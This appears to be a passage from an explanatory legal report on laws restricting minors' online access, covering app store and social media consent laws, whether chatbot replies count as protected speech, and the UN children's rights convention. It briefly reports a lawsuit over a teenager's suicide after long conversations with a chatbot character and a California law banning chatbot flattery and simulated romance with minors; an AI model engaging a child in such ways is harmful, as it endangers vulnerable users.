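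On 6 July the Supreme Court declined to intervene, so the whole act is in force while the lawsuits continue (Totenberg and Martin, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*). That order isn't a ruling that the act is constitutional.

The Texas act is much harder to defend under *Paxton* than the pornography law because it covers newspapers, religious texts and chemistry games, which minors have a right to read or play. A 16-year-old whose parents refuse consent can't download a news app, and an adult must pass an age check to get one. Texas can argue that the act regulates purchases and supports parents, whatever the app contains.

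Laws on social media accounts raise the same issue. In June 2026, another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, upheld an Ohio law that requires a parent's permission before under-16s open accounts on some platforms. NetChoice is preparing to take the case to the Supreme Court, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026). Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology blog Techdirt, see the ruling as proof that the reasoning in *Paxton* is spreading beyond pornography. If the Court takes the case, it could decide how far states may regulate fully protected speech.

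### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. The best-known ruling came from a Florida trial court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI character. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined at that early stage to hold that the character's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the question.

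There are at least three ways to argue that the First Amendment applies:

- **The developer is speaking.** A company chooses training data, writes instructions and decides what the model should refuse. These choices look more like editing than a feed that follows users' clicks does. But nobody at the company intends or even sees a particular reply. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt about content decisions that a company hands over to AI.
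- **The user has a right to receive it.** People have a right to read, and a reply about contraception may be as useful to a teenager as a leaflet. This argument doesn't require the chatbot or its developer to be a speaker.
- **The output is part of a protected work.** *Brown* protects games, and a game character's improvised lines might share that protection.

The more firmly a company insists that an AI feature's replies are the company's own speech, the harder it becomes for the company to deny responsibility for them.

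If courts treat the replies as speech, provisions of the new chatbot laws will face different levels of scrutiny. California's Adam's Law switches off memory and notifications for minors regardless of the conversation's topic, so those rules are probably content-neutral. Its bans on simulated romance, excessive praise and claims of consciousness depend on what the chatbot says. Requiring reminders that the user is talking to AI forces a company to make a statement, but courts usually allow states to require short factual disclosures about a product.

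### Children's rights under the UN convention

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child covers a wider set of rights than the First Amendment. Nearly every country has ratified it, but the United States has only signed it. In 2021 the UN committee that monitors the convention published General Comment 25, which explains how children's rights apply online. The comment isn't binding, but it guides how governments interpret the treaty.

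| Right | What it supports | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from violence and exploitation | Limits on contact by strangers; no profiling of children for advertising | Leaving children to protect themselves |
| Privacy | Private defaults and little data collection | Routine monitoring; intrusive age checks |
| Access to information | Material and explanations suited to a child's age | Filters that block health advice |
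| Participation | Asking minors about designs and laws | Shutting them out of public discussion |
| Growing autonomy | More freedom at 16 than at 8 | The same restrictions for everyone under 18 |

The rights in the table support design duties more than they support excluding minors, because private accounts and overnight limits on notifications let minors stay on the service. But the convention permits some age limits. It allows restrictions on expression that are lawful and necessary for certain purposes, and General Comment 25 endorses robust age verification for products that are illegal for children to use.

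A blanket ban is hard to justify as necessary if it barely changes how many minors use the platforms, as in the first three months of Australia's ban. A government could still argue that a ban will help more by delaying the next generation's first accounts. The argument for excluding minors is stronger with AI characters designed for romance, because minors lose little access to information.

Parental monitoring raises a separate problem because children have privacy rights against their parents as well as against companies. General Comment 25 says that monitoring should be proportionate and reflect the child's growing capacities, and warns that it can stop a child from contacting a helpline. Under Meta's settlement, parents will get daily notices of new adult contacts. These could expose a groomer targeting a 13-year-old, but an abusive father could also learn from them that his 17-year-old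 daughter has contacted a youth worker.

### Design, content and the chill on readers

Supporters of design rules say these rules regulate conduct and data. EPIC (2026) argues that companies add features to maximise engagement whatever the content. If every post on a platform were replaced with a different one, a midnight curfew on notifications or a private default would work the same way, but the impact assessments that the Ninth Circuit blocked would not, because their results depend on how harmful the posts are. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions* makes much the same distinction, welcoming the 2024 ruling while noting that privacy rules that don't depend on content are often constitutional.

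A law that passes this test can still be struck down. A two-hour daily limit applies regardless of content, but it still restricts how much lawful speech a teenager can read or watch. If a court applied intermediate scrutiny, the state would have to show that the limit serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Evidence that time limits help minors would then matter a great deal, and there is little of it.

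Opponents are right that someone has to judge content before a law can keep "harmful" material from minors, but this objection is much weaker against rules on location or notifications. The strength of their second argument, that age checks discourage everyone from lawful reading, depends on how ages are checked. Suppose a fifth of the 9,000 adult users in the earlier chatbot example would refuse to prove their age. A compulsory check at sign-up would turn away 1,800 of them. If the service instead inferred ages and asked for proof only from the 450 adults it misjudged as minors, 90 would refuse, and they would still get the minors' version. But inference means analysing everyone's behaviour, which may make some people more careful about what they read.

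A company can avoid both problems by giving everyone the protections meant for minors, which is why that option helped California's design code in court. The same option is a much weaker defense of Adam's Law, because its default limits on time and memory would restrict adults far more than California's code would.
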